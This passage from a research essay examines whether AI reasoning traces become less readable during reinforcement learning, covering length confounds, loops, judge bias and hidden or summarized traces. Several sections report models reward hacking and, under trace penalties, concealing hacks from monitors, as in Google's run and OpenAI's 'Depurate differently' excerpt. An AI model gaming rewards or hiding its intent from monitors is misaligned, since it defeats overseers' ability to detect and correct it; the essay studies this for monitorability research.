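The result most likely depends on what the training rewards. The Olmo model was trained only on mathematics, with no reward for following instructions about its reasoning, so it could settle into one way of reasoning and lose the ability to depart from it. Frontier models also train on tasks that reward following instructions, and that skill may carry over to their reasoning traces. This explanation also fits the role of model-generated data, since a model can learn flexible reasoning by imitating another model that has it. OpenAI could test this by training two copies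 of one base model, one on mathematics alone and the other with instruction-following tasks added.

Longer traces could also lower the score. Suppose a model has to write in lowercase, slips in 1% of its sentences, and fails the whole trace if it slips once. A trace of 20 sentences would pass about 82% of the time, but a trace of 250 sentences would pass only 8% of the time, even though the model controls each sentence equally well. If the Olmo model's traces grew during training, part of its decline may have come from this. Trace length can't explain Astra's gain, because that comparison covers traces of similar length.

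Controllability also depends on the developer. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models, including weaker ones, score higher than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro still outscored newer models in October 2026. METR (2026) raised scores by several percentage points with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Because the scores change this easily, they are a poor indicator of how much reinforcement learning a model has had.

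This score is an even poorer indicator of readability, because it measures what a model can do with its trace on request, and readers mostly care about how the model writes without such instructions. One instruction in OpenAI's experiments was to leave out the spaces between words. A model that obeyed would get credit for control but produce a trace that is tiresome to read, while one that failed would continue in normal English. Another model might use the same control to write more clearly when asked.

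OpenAI's Olmo experiment could still help answer the readability question. The researchers must have sampled traces from at least two points in the run to find the tenfold drop, and Olmo is an open model that would suit a clean readability curve. Scoring its traces for readability, with the extra instructions removed, would take OpenAI little extra work.

### Model size under a fixed recipe

Comparing released models from the same family doesn't reliably show how size affects drift under the same training, because developers may train the smaller models to imitate the largest instead of repeating its reinforcement learning. A difference in readability between a small model and a large one could then come from how they were trained rather than their size.

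A few of the experiments described earlier varied model size while keeping the method roughly the same, but on a small scale. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each trained two sizes of Qwen3 model without a language reward, and all four models almost entirely stopped using the target language. This is little evidence that a somewhat larger model resists switching language, though each pair covers only about a doubling in size and shows only the end of training. Size can also affect which familiar style a model comes to favour. Zhao and colleagues' smaller model came to favour code, and their larger one prose.

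A proper test would train several sizes with the same recipe and score readability at regular checkpoints. Even then, the same recipe can amount to very different training. Suppose a small model gets each attempt at a question right half the time and a large one gets it right 95% of the time. With 16 attempts per question, the small model will almost never have a group in which every attempt succeeds. The large model will have one

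$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

or 44% of the time. The outcome reward teaches nothing in those groups. At an equal number of steps, the large model would have learned from little more than half as many questions, and its traces might look more stable for that reason alone.

The researchers could avoid this by choosing questions for each size so that all models start with similar success rates, although the questions would then differ. They could also keep the same questions and count only the groups that produced a non-zero advantage. I expect the two designs to disagree somewhat, and reporting both would show how much of any size effect comes from the difficulty of the questions.

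Companies with frontier models could make a simpler comparison using checkpoints they already have. For each release, they could score the readability of reasoning traces on the same set of questions before and after reinforcement learning, which would largely remove the effect of differences in pretraining and starting data. They could then publish the change in readability for each generation without disclosing the size of the training budget.

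## Separating longer traces from less readable ones

Comparing a model's traces before and after reinforcement learning can still mislead if they get longer during training, as they often do. The Chinese company MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that its model's responses kept getting longer during training, reaching an average of more than 20,000 tokens on competition mathematics and programming problems. R1-Zero's responses also jumped in length when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

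A longer trace gives a model more chances to write something unreadable. The share of traces with an unreadable stretch can therefore rise even if the model is no more likely to start writing unreadably at any given point.

### How length alone can look like a decline

Suppose that at every token, a model has one chance in 50,000 of falling into an unreadable stretch. The probability that a trace of $L$ tokens contains at least one is

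$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{L}$$

The chance that a trace contains some unreadable text is about 9.5% at 5,000 tokens and 45% at 30,000. If training lengthened the traces from 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, the share that stayed readable throughout would fall from about 90% to 55%, even if the model's rate of unreadable text per token did not change. Anyone who had to read whole traces would still be worse off, but the cause would be length rather than language drift, and shorter traces would solve the problem.

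The share of a trace that is unreadable depends on whether the model returns to readable text after a bad stretch begins. If each bad stretch lasts 50 tokens, about 0.1% of the text is unreadable at any trace length. If the text stays unreadable from the first bad token onward, the average unreadable share rises from about 5% for a 5,000-token trace to 25% for a 30,000-token one.

A model that never recovers after breaking down will also have most of its unreadable text late in its traces. In this example, 2% of traces have broken down by token 1,000 and 45% by token 30,000, even though the risk is the same at every token. Finding more gibberish near the end of long traces therefore doesn't show that the model becomes more likely to break down as a trace gets longer.

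### Scoring by position and matching checkpoints

One way to correct for trace length is to record where unreadable text begins. Researchers can split each trace into windows of 1,000 tokens, then divide the number of traces that first become unreadable in a window by the number still readable at its start. In the example, the result would be about 2% in every window. If an early and a late checkpoint have the same rates, longer traces explain the apparent decline. Higher rates at the late checkpoint in the same windows would mean that the model itself has changed.

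*Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of long answers rather than reasoning traces, similarly separates the chance that an answer collapses from where the collapse occurs. In the study, 995 of 2,958 answers from GPT-4o mini collapsed, meaning they lost their structure or stopped early.

The other correction is to compare checkpoints at matched length and difficulty. The simplest way is to give both checkpoints the same questions and score only the first 5,000 tokens of each trace. Both checkpoints in the example would then have an unreadable stretch in about 9.5% of traces.

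Matching traces by total length is less reliable because breakdowns can make traces long. A trace that would have ended at 6,000 tokens may get stuck in a loop and run to the limit, so the longest traces will include many broken ones. Traces of the same length may also come from questions of different difficulty. An early checkpoint might write 20,000 tokens only on the hardest questions, while a later one does so on ordinary questions. Comparing those traces could make the later checkpoint look more readable than it is.

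Comparing checkpoints on the same questions removes most of this problem, but those questions become easier for the model as it improves. Restricting the comparison to questions that both checkpoints solve about equally often would help show whether the result holds despite this.

Published work contains versions of both corrections, but not for successive checkpoints. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* scored partial traces only on problems that all 12 of its reasoning models had solved. The more accurate reasoning models tended to write traces that helped weaker models less (correlation −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length). The study measured position as a percentage of the trace, so the halfway point could be token 2,500 in one trace and token 15,000 in another. Its choice of problems also left out the hardest ones, where breakdowns are probably most common.

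Comparing several traces for the same question controls for difficulty more directly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of 30 competition problems. On several problems, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. The same design would work for measuring how readability changes with trace length.

### Where traces break down

Of the published evidence, *MiniMax-M1* comes closest to showing a training trend. MiniMax raised the model's output limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in training at each stage, the later parts of responses degraded into incoherent or garbled text, and perplexity rose at the same time. The timing suggests that training was changing the model, but responses were also getting longer within each stage. MiniMax does not report how often garbled text appeared at each position in a response, which would separate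 the two effects.

There are better measurements of repetition in finished models. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) divided traces into chunks at blank lines and counted a chunk as repetitive if it meant nearly the same as an earlier one. They then found the point where sustained repetition began. The table gives the percentage of repetitive chunks before and after that point for two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

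| Model and temperature | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, temperature 0 | 9, then 95 | 12, then 99 | 17, then 97 |
| Qwen 1.5B, temperature 0.6 | 8, then 51 | 9, then 60 | 9, then 94 |
| Qwen 7B, temperature 0 | 7, then 90 | 10, then 82 | 13, then 96 |
| Qwen 7B, temperature 0.6 | 2, then 22 | 3, then 14 | 2, then 43 |

Some increase is inevitable because the researchers split the traces where repetition began, so the size of the second figure is more informative. At temperature 0, the models almost never stopped repeating themselves, but at 0.6 the 7-billion-parameter model often returned to writing new text.

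A model can fall into a loop abruptly. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's uncertainty about its next token dropped towards zero as a loop began. The reasoning had usually started going in circles earlier, while the wording still varied, so scoring only exact repetition would put the start of the problem too late. A detector that read the model's internal activity could often warn of a loop more than 1,000 tokens before the text repeated, but it also raised false alarms on roughly a quarter to a third of normal traces.

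Duan and colleagues also compared models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Qwen3-8B repeated whole statements on 10.4% of them, compared with 1.7% for its base model. Reasoning models usually write much longer responses than base models, so some of that gap may come from length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus offers a closer comparison because it is Phi-4-reasoning with a short phase of outcome-based reinforcement learning added. Their total loop rates were almost the same, at 41.9% and 41.2%. That is mildly reassuring, but we can't infer much about long runs from such a short phase of training.

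Breakdowns can come early. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) tested models on copying data points from charts. When one fine-tuned model stopped following the chart and began inventing a pattern, it typically did so within the first 8% of its output.

Prompt length can also matter. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes R1 searching for a fact in a prompt of about 120,000 tokens. In one case, the trace broke off after about 20 words and continued with an irrelevant Chinese explanation of a programming technique. This failure came early in the trace but late in the context. The example is anecdotal, and R1 found the right fact in 95% of the tests, but it is a good reason to record position in the whole context as well as in the trace.

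### Temperature and length limits

Temperature has opposite effects on two kinds of unreadable text. Lowering it makes loops more common. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this for every open reasoning model tested on competition mathematics. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but Duan and colleagues still saw models repeat strings of digits at a temperature of 1.0.

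When training R1, DeepSeek found that incoherent text is more likely at higher temperatures. Jose likewise says, in a comment quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, that a low temperature reduces unreadable traces. So if a developer changes the temperature between checkpoints, loops could increase while gibberish declines, or the reverse.

Length limits affect how much repetition the data contains. In tests for *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 got stuck repeating a paragraph in 27 of 1,500 calls at temperature 0 and continued until it hit a limit of 32,768 or 65,536 tokens. A loop that began at token 5,000 would add about 28,000 tokens of repetition under the lower limit and 61,000 under the higher one. Raising the limit during training could therefore greatly increase the unreadable share of the text even if loops started no more often.

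### Why long traces might break down

Sampling error is the simplest explanation, since an unlucky token stays in the context for everything that follows. Researchers can test this by keeping the checkpoint fixed and changing only how it samples.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from Zyphra whose traces sometimes contained a random token, such as a Tibetan character, in the middle of normal reasoning. The most likely next token at that point was usually sensible, but many extremely unlikely tokens together had enough probability for the sampler to pick one occasionally. In the worst checkpoint tested, excluding tokens less than one hundred-thousandth as likely as the top choice reduced flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%. If those responses averaged 10,000 tokens, the original rate would be about one bad token in 45,000,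 close to the rate in the example.

That is strong evidence that sampling caused these stray tokens, but not that errors accumulated, since the text after a stray token mostly continued as if it weren't there. Training could still make the problem worse, because Washbourne and colleagues found that rewarding successful traces that contained gibberish was likely to reinforce the gibberish. Longer traces contain more stray tokens for training to reinforce, so length could eventually raise the rate per token too.

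Sampling error explains loops less well, since they are most common when sampling has no randomness. To test whether the earlier text was causing a loop, Pipis and colleagues took a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model just before it began to loop and had its larger teacher model continue it. The teacher made progress without looping. This is only one trace, but in this case the earlier text wasn't enough to cause a loop by itself.

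Hard questions could make traces both longer and more confused. Pipis and colleagues found that the small model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. M2.5's failures also clustered on particular questions, including one that it failed under every version of the prompt. If every token carried the same risk of failure, this clustering would occur only if those questions also led to much longer traces.

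To separate difficulty from length, researchers could give models easy work that takes a lot of text, such as hundreds of simple sums. If breakdowns become more frequent per token as the work continues, difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The chart study is a rough version of this test. On real charts, a prompt that asked for more data points raised the collapse rate of every model in the comparison, which didn't include the fine-tuned model. But a longer output has more chances to collapse, and the extra points may have been harder to read from the chart.

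A third explanation is that models get poor training on late tokens. MiniMax found that wrong answers grew in length much faster than correct ones during training, so the last part of the context window contained mostly wrong answers. Training repeatedly penalized what the model wrote there and gave it few successful examples. MiniMax attributes the garbled endings to this imbalance.

Part of the imbalance came from giving every token equal weight, which *DAPO* had adopted to discourage gibberish in long answers. Equal weight also makes a long wrong answer count for more in total, so it may help with one problem while contributing to another. MiniMax responded by stopping repetitive responses early, rebalancing the weights and limiting the size of updates. Because it made these changes together, we can't tell which one helped. Two runs that differed only in how they weighted late tokens would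 test the explanation properly.

Pipis and colleagues show that imperfect learning can cause loops even without that imbalance. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back over earlier work 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four alternatives will split the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, so at temperature 0 the model goes back every time. They demonstrated this in small models trained to find paths through a network of points.

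The last possibility is that some unreadable text is private shorthand that helps the model reason. Sullivan and Koller favour this explanation of Jose's finding that removing the unreadable parts of traces considerably harmed performance. But removing any part of a trace may harm performance, and nostalgebraist's rerun casts doubt on the R1 traces. A fairer test would compare deleting an unreadable stretch with deleting a readable one of the same length from a similar position. If both lowered accuracy equally, the model would probably be using the unreadable text.

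Repeated text in loops, by contrast, evidently contributed little to accuracy. Xie and colleagues cut off traces when a detector recognized repetition, then prompted the model to finish its answer. At temperature 0, this nearly halved the length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500, while accuracy went from 72.2% to 72.6%. However, the detector recognizes only repetition, so it would miss a dense shorthand that never repeats.

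## Ruling out other causes of an apparent trend

Trace length can change between an early checkpoint and a late one, and developers also adjust the tasks, graders and sampling settings during a run. Two released models may differ in almost every part of their training. Any of these differences can create an apparent decline in readability, or exaggerate or hide a real one.

| What differs | Likely bias | Known case | Control |
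|---|---|---|---|
| Readable starting data | Hides a decline, at least at first | R1 compared with R1-Zero | Give every run the same start and score it before training |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's traces | Carries over the older model's habits, or a cleaned-up version of them | R1 learned from rewritten R1-Zero traces | Treat related models as one case |
| Task mix | Either direction | ProRL added instruction-following tasks just as responses lengthened | Keep the training mix constant and test on fixed questions |
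| Safety training | Either direction | Loops in the released o3 | Use checkpoints from before it |
| Sampling settings | Low temperature adds loops, high temperature adds stray words | Stray tokens in ZAYA1-8B | Use the same settings for every checkpoint |
| Faulty hosting | Exaggerates unreadability | Jose's result for R1 | Run the published weights directly |
| A judge with the model's habits | Hides a decline | Suspected only | Use an unrelated judge, and people |
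| Random seed | Either direction | Llama models from different seeds read each other's traces poorly | Repeat each run with several seeds |
| Pressure on the trace | Usually makes text look cleaner | Google's small training run | Keep traces away from every grader |

### Starting points and training tasks

A model's starting point affects how its traces change during training, as well as its first readability score. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a starting model can shape later reinforcement learning. The selection formula given earlier, $\pi \cdot \bar{A}$, has this property. Suppose an odd word appears in 0.1% of one model's traces and 5% of another's, and traces with the word have a mean advantage of 0.1 in both. The first batch reinforces the word 50 times as strongly in the second model. After the same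 number of steps of identical training, the two models could have very different vocabularies.

Fine-tuning on an older model's traces can introduce hard-to-read words before reinforcement learning begins. If the developer filters out the unreadable traces first, the new model starts with a cleaner style than the old model's training produced. Three readable models in a row from one company may therefore reflect a single round of filtering.

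A change in the mix of training tasks can make readability appear to decline even if the model writes as before on every kind of task. Suppose 95% of its mathematics traces are readable and 70% of its programming traces are. If programming makes up 20% of the tasks early in training and 60% later, the overall readable share in the training logs falls from 90% to 80%. Scoring traces on a fixed set of test questions removes this effect, but not any real change in style caused by the new tasks. To measure that change, researchers could copy the model just before the mix changes, then train one copy on the old mix and the other on the new one.

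### Faulty hosts and familiar judges

A hosting fault can create a false difference between models or hide a real one. According to nostalgebraist, Jose's original unreadability scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1, so DeepSeek's cold-start data and language reward appeared to have made little difference. When R1 was rerun on another host, it scored 2.3. If the R1-Zero score was sound, the gap between the models was nearly eight times as large as it had first appeared.

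Jose may have run into the fault by filtering out hosts that served R1 in quantized form, with its weights stored at lower precision to save memory. This was a sensible precaution, but Jose recalls that the hosts with readable traces were the ones marked as quantized, and that excluding them left mostly unreadable traces.

In nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured copies of R1 lapse into strings of unrelated words in their final answers as well as their traces. Most developers train their models to write clear answers, so drift caused by an outcome reward should mainly affect the trace, and gibberish in both suggests a configuration fault. Researchers should also check that their copy of the model matches the developer's published benchmark scores before they judge its prose.

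A judge model can miss a decline in readability if it shares the habits of the model it judges, for example because both learned from the same older traces. It is uncertain whether shared habits help a judge read the traces. o3 couldn't explain its own odd words when nostalgebraist asked it to, but Schoen objects that a model may be able to use such words in its private reasoning but fail to interpret them in a user's message.

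Scoring every checkpoint with two judges from unrelated families would test for this bias. If a related judge's scores fell from 90 to 88 over training while an unrelated judge's fell from 90 to 75, shared habits would be a likely explanation, and human readers could determine which judge was right. Both judges should be fixed versions, since a company can update a hosted model partway through a study.

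### Pressure on the trace

Training can change the trace directly if a grader reads it or if the developer fine-tunes the model on selected traces. It can also change the trace indirectly. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so rewards for a polite, tidy answer may also affect the reasoning. These effects can make readability appear to hold steady or even recover, and such a trend doesn't show what outcome-based training alone would have done.

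The best measurement of direct pressure comes from the small Google run mentioned earlier, which wasn't part of any production model. Google analyzed this existing run to estimate the effect of training on reasoning traces. It published the figures in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety and security report for that model, and Cheng quotes the passage. Hacking-related words in the traces fell by 61%, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

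If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the solution features, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only 10%, from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell 61%, so most of that drop probably came from mentions becoming shorter or vaguer, or from fewer traces discussing a shortcut without taking it. A word count would therefore give a poor estimate of how many hacks a monitor could still catch by reading the traces.

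Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, so pressure on the reasoning is the most likely reason the model stopped mentioning it in the other run. But there was apparently only one run of each kind, so chance differences between seeds could explain some of the gap. Google also measured disclosure rather than readability. A penalty on odd vocabulary could have a similar effect, since training might remove "overshadow" from a trace without making the step it stood for any clearer.

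Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn of the same problem with monitors. If training penalizes whatever a monitor flags, the model can learn hacks that the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may fail later. They propose confining what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights, then deleting those weights after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some the monitors couldn't detect. The method might let developers discourage cheating without teaching the model to hide it, though the experiments didn't test readability.

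Pressure on traces doesn't always make them cleaner. The released o3 had more loops in its traces than earlier checkpoints did, apparently because of safety training that included fine-tuning on traces. Researchers can't correct for such pressure by subtracting a standard amount from the readability score, so they have to keep it out of the training run.

Researchers with access to the graders can easily test for accidental pressure on the trace. They can replace the trace in a finished response with an unrelated one, leave the answer unchanged and score the response again. If the reward changes, the trace is affecting the score. Running this test on a few hundred responses per task type before training would catch most such errors. It wouldn't catch spillover from the answers, so a clean run should also avoid rewarding answer style.

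### Why Claude is weak evidence for either side

Anthropic's Claude models write traces in clear, friendly English, but this is weaker evidence than it seemed against the view that wording drifts by default, because Anthropic has disclosed that training involved the traces. According to nostalgebraist's description of the disclosure, the company accidentally sent traces to the reinforcement learning grader in some share of episodes for several recent models, without instructions on how to treat them. Schoen also refers to training on traces in models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

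Schoen suspects that every Claude model has in effect had substantial training on its traces, either because the grader saw them or because new models started from older models' reasoning. As one piece of evidence, Schoen says that Claude's traces seem to lack even the mild compression that a length penalty should encourage, such as "linter complaining" in place of a full sentence. This is suggestive, but it depends on Anthropic having used a length penalty, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

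We therefore can't conclude from Claude that traces stay readable when developers put no pressure on them, or that pressure keeps them readable, because no public Claude model was trained without it. nostalgebraist doubts that a grader with no instructions about the trace would do much to clarify it, especially since OpenAI's more deliberate training on o3's traces seems to have made them worse. nostalgebraist's wider argument also doesn't depend on Claude, since it rests on models from many other companies.

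If the grader had access to the traces on only some tasks, Anthropic could learn something from the accident by comparing how readability changed on those tasks and on the rest. Faster improvement on the exposed tasks would suggest that the grader affected the writing. Equal changes would be harder to interpret, because a style learned on the exposed tasks could spread to the others.

### Measuring the pressure on one word

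Researchers can try to measure how much each part of training contributes to the spread of a particular word, instead of removing suspected causes one at a time. Apollo Research designed Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), published on December 3, 2026, for this kind of question. TSD quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and tested it on several reinforcement learning setups.

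*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* is a separate paper with a similar aim, and its formula is simple enough to apply to a word. It is the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

Here $s_t$ is a trace's score for the trait at step $t$, and $T_t$ is the average score over all the traces the model might write. The weight $\omega_t$ is the probability of a trace after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive if the update makes high-scoring traces more probable. The other term, *transmission*, covers any change in the score of the same trace.

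For an unusual word, let $s$ be 1 if a trace contains "overshadow" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 2% of traces contain it, and one update makes those traces 10% more probable on average. The selection term is

$$0.02 \times 1.10 - 0.02 = 0.002$$

so the share rises from 2% to 2.2%. Transmission is zero because a trace either contains the word or doesn't, whichever checkpoint wrote it. For a readability score from a judge model, transmission is zero only if the judge stays the same. If researchers switched judges between checkpoints, the effect of the switch would appear in the transmission term.

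Researchers would sample traces from one checkpoint and calculate the probability the next checkpoint assigns to each. The hitchhiking study tested this method on sycophancy in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and earned reward only for correct answers. The training hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, with three seeds for each level of accuracy. After each of 100 updates, the researchers used 512 fixed questions with wrong hints to estimate how much more the model followed the hints than before the update. The running total of these estimates closely matched direct measurements.

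The selection term shows how fast a word is spreading, but not which reward is responsible. GRPO makes a further split fairly easy, because the advantage divides into one part for each reward. Suppose a recipe rewards correct answers and penalizes length. Traces with "overshadow" earn 0.02 more than average for correctness and 0.06 more than average because they are shorter. If the standard deviation of the total reward is 0.4, their mean advantage is

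$$\frac{0.02}{0.4} + \frac{0.06}{0.4} = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20$$

Three-quarters of the pressure to use the word more often comes from the length penalty. A plot of the word's frequency against training steps would show the same rise whichever reward caused it.

This is still a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the word helps the model. Testing that would require removing the word, as suggested for o3's odd words, and the test would have the same limits.

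Long traces also make the estimate noisy. If an update raises the average log-probability per token by 0.001, a 10,000-token trace becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. A few such traces could dominate the covariance. The method therefore works best on checkpoints one update apart, and researchers may have to apply it to short excerpts.

### A minimal clean experiment

A small experiment could remove most of these confounds at once. It would use one open base model with public pretraining data, such as an Olmo model, so that researchers could check how much reasoning text that data contained. Training would start from both the base model and a copy fine-tuned on readable traces.

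Each starting point would get three runs of 8,000 reinforcement learning steps, each with a different random seed. The reward would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. There would be no language reward, length penalty, KL penalty or grader with access to the trace. The task mix, temperature and length limit would stay fixed.

Each start would also get one control run with shuffled rewards. The checker would score the 16 attempts at each question as usual, but the software would then reassign the scores among them at random. The advantages would have the same spread but no link to success, so the control would measure how much wording drifts by chance.

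A learning rate that suits one kind of run may not suit another. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) found that when training methods were compared at a single shared rate, the result could differ by a factor of two depending on the rate chosen. That study measured accuracy after distillation, but the risk is similar here, and a short pilot at two or three rates would show whether the choice of rate matters.

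Researchers would save the model at the start of training and at steps 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. They would also save the update that follows each checkpoint, for use in the Price equation. Every checkpoint would answer the same 200 questions, none of them used in training, on the same machines and software. Scoring only the first 2,000 tokens of each trace would limit the effect of length.

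Two unrelated judge models would score every trace. People would also read 70 traces per run, drawn from the start of training, step 1,000 and step 8,000, in random order and without labels. They would explain a marked step in their own words, and a second person would check the explanation against the working. Afterward, the readers would guess whether each trace came from early or late in training, to test whether its style gave this away.

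Pooling three seeds gives 210 traces per start at each of these points. If the traces are independent, that is about enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of steps that readers explain correctly. If results differ greatly between seeds, the study would need more runs, not just more traces. At five minutes each, the 1,680 readings would take 140 hours.

Computing would cost far more than reading the traces. If each of the eight runs used 16,000 GPU hours, as ProRL did, the total would be 128,000, about a quarter more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Stopping the runs at 2,000 steps would save most of that time but leave open whether readability declines with longer training.

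The researchers should write down what counts as a decline before they see any scores. In the learning-rate study, researchers fixed a threshold of 4 percentage points for testing their main hypothesis, and the hypothesis failed. A similar rule here might require readers' success to fall by at least 10 points between the start and step 8,000 in all three seeds.

If readability fell in runs from both starting points but held steady in the shuffled runs, the outcome reward would be the likely cause. A similar fall in the shuffled runs would suggest chance drift from the updates. If readability fell only in the runs from the base model, the readable starting data would have kept the other runs' traces readable for at least 8,000 steps, and developers would have an easy remedy that doesn't require grading the trace.

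## What hidden and summarized traces prevent outsiders from measuring

Independent researchers could run that experiment on an open model such as Olmo. They can't run it on most frontier models, because the companies that train them keep the raw traces private. Outsiders see a rewritten version or nothing, and they know the originals only from excerpts that someone chose to publish.

### What users see

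| Models | What a customer can see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | A summary, on request |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full trace |
| Claude 4 models | A summary, with the full trace only by arrangement |
| Claude 5 and later models | Nothing by default, a summary on request |
| Google's Gemini models | A summary |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss | The full trace |

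OpenAI hid the reasoning tokens of its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024, according to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). OpenAI now offers summaries instead of the raw text, according to its current developer guide, *Reasoning models*. It can also return the whole trace in encrypted form, which customers can't read but their software can send back with the next request. Summaries were still available in September 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through Vercel.

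OpenAI wrote in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that it wants to leave traces free of strong training pressure so that monitors can rely on them. Unrestricted traces may contain text that breaks its usage policies, so it suggests having a separate model summarize or clean them up for users.

Anthropic has gone from returning Claude's full reasoning trace to returning none of it by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returns the full trace. For Claude 4, the company switched to summaries, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* justified in October 2025 as "preventing misuse". Customers who wanted the full text had to contact their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the equivalent guide for Amazon's cloud service. By July 2026, Anthropic was leaving out the thinking text on Claude 5 and later models unless the customer asked for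 a summary. With Claude Fable 5.1, the short notes that the model writes between tool calls also arrive empty by default. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1* warns that an agent may therefore appear silent for minutes.

The evidence on Google is more limited. *Hidden chain of thought*, an explainer for developers, reports that Gemini returns a summary rather than the raw trace.

Developers of open-weight models can't hide the trace from people who run the weights themselves, since those people receive every token. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with a readable trace, but in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* it ruled out offering one for its hosted models "for the time being".

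### A clear summary of an unclear trace

A summarizer is a language model that writes fluent prose, so the clarity of a summary reflects the summarizer's writing. Suppose a model has to fit two meetings into one room. An early checkpoint writes, "The first meeting ends at 10:30 and the second starts at 10:15, so they overlap. I'll move the second to 11:00." A late checkpoint writes, "M1 10:30 M2 10:15 → vantage parted, M2 illusions 11 ok." A summarizer could turn either trace into "The meetings overlapped, so I moved the second one to 11:00."

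On Google DeepMind's scale, the first trace might get a 4 and the second a 1, while both summaries would get a 4. A readability curve based on summaries would be flat even though the traces had become much harder to read.

The summarizer can use the times to guess the rest of the garbled version without understanding it. A wrong guess would be just as readable. For example, if a summarizer interpreted o3's "aggregator" literally, the user would get a clear sentence with the wrong meaning.

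Outsiders also can't reliably infer changes in the traces from changes in the summaries. AWS notes that the summarizer's prompt may change, so the summaries can differ over time even if the underlying traces don't.

Customers can still measure how long the traces are, because Anthropic charges for all the thinking tokens a model generates, including those the customer never sees. If the number of billed thinking tokens for the same questions fell from 8,000 to 4,000 with a new model, its traces would be half as long. But customers couldn't tell from the bill whether the new model was taking fewer steps or writing the same steps in shorthand, and only the shorthand would necessarily make the reasoning harder to follow.

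### How pieces of hidden traces get out

Some of the best-known examples of strange reasoning come from outside evaluators. METR's excerpt from GPT-5, which includes the phrase "Ear illusions", shows that such text exists but not how common it is. If an evaluator reads 10,000 traces and publishes the five strangest, those five could look the same whether 0.1% of the traces are gibberish (about ten) or 10% are (about 1,000).

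Developers can publish rates in system cards, as OpenAI did for non-Latin tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex. But they decide which figures to publish and for which models, and they can drop a measure from the next card. When a figure is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the result was bad, uninteresting or never calculated.

Laboratories also publish excerpts in their own research, usually to illustrate something other than readability. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* includes raw traces in which a model plans to cheat on programming tasks. OpenAI found these examples with a monitor based on GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't produce reasoning traces. A trace too garbled for GPT-4o to recognize as cheating was unlikely to be included, so the published examples favour readable traces.

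In another pair of excerpts from the same study, a normally trained model writes in plain English that it will skip all the tests. The other model, which OpenAI penalized for such thoughts, writes clipped lines, including "Depurate differently", and then makes a test pass trivially without saying that it will. The penalty may have damaged the prose as well as hiding the intent, but the pair can't establish a difference in style, because OpenAI chose it to show hidden intent and it includes only one trace from each model.

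Even AI laboratories have trouble comparing their models with one another's. The outside models in OpenAI's December 2025 monitorability evaluation were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, all of which gave access to full traces. The evaluation didn't include Anthropic's later models, which return summaries.

Access to the raw traces works best, because the evaluator can choose what to read. Apollo Research had this access for several of o3's training checkpoints, but most evaluators test a model shortly before release, when they can measure readability at only one point in training.

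### What the UK AI Security Institute could measure

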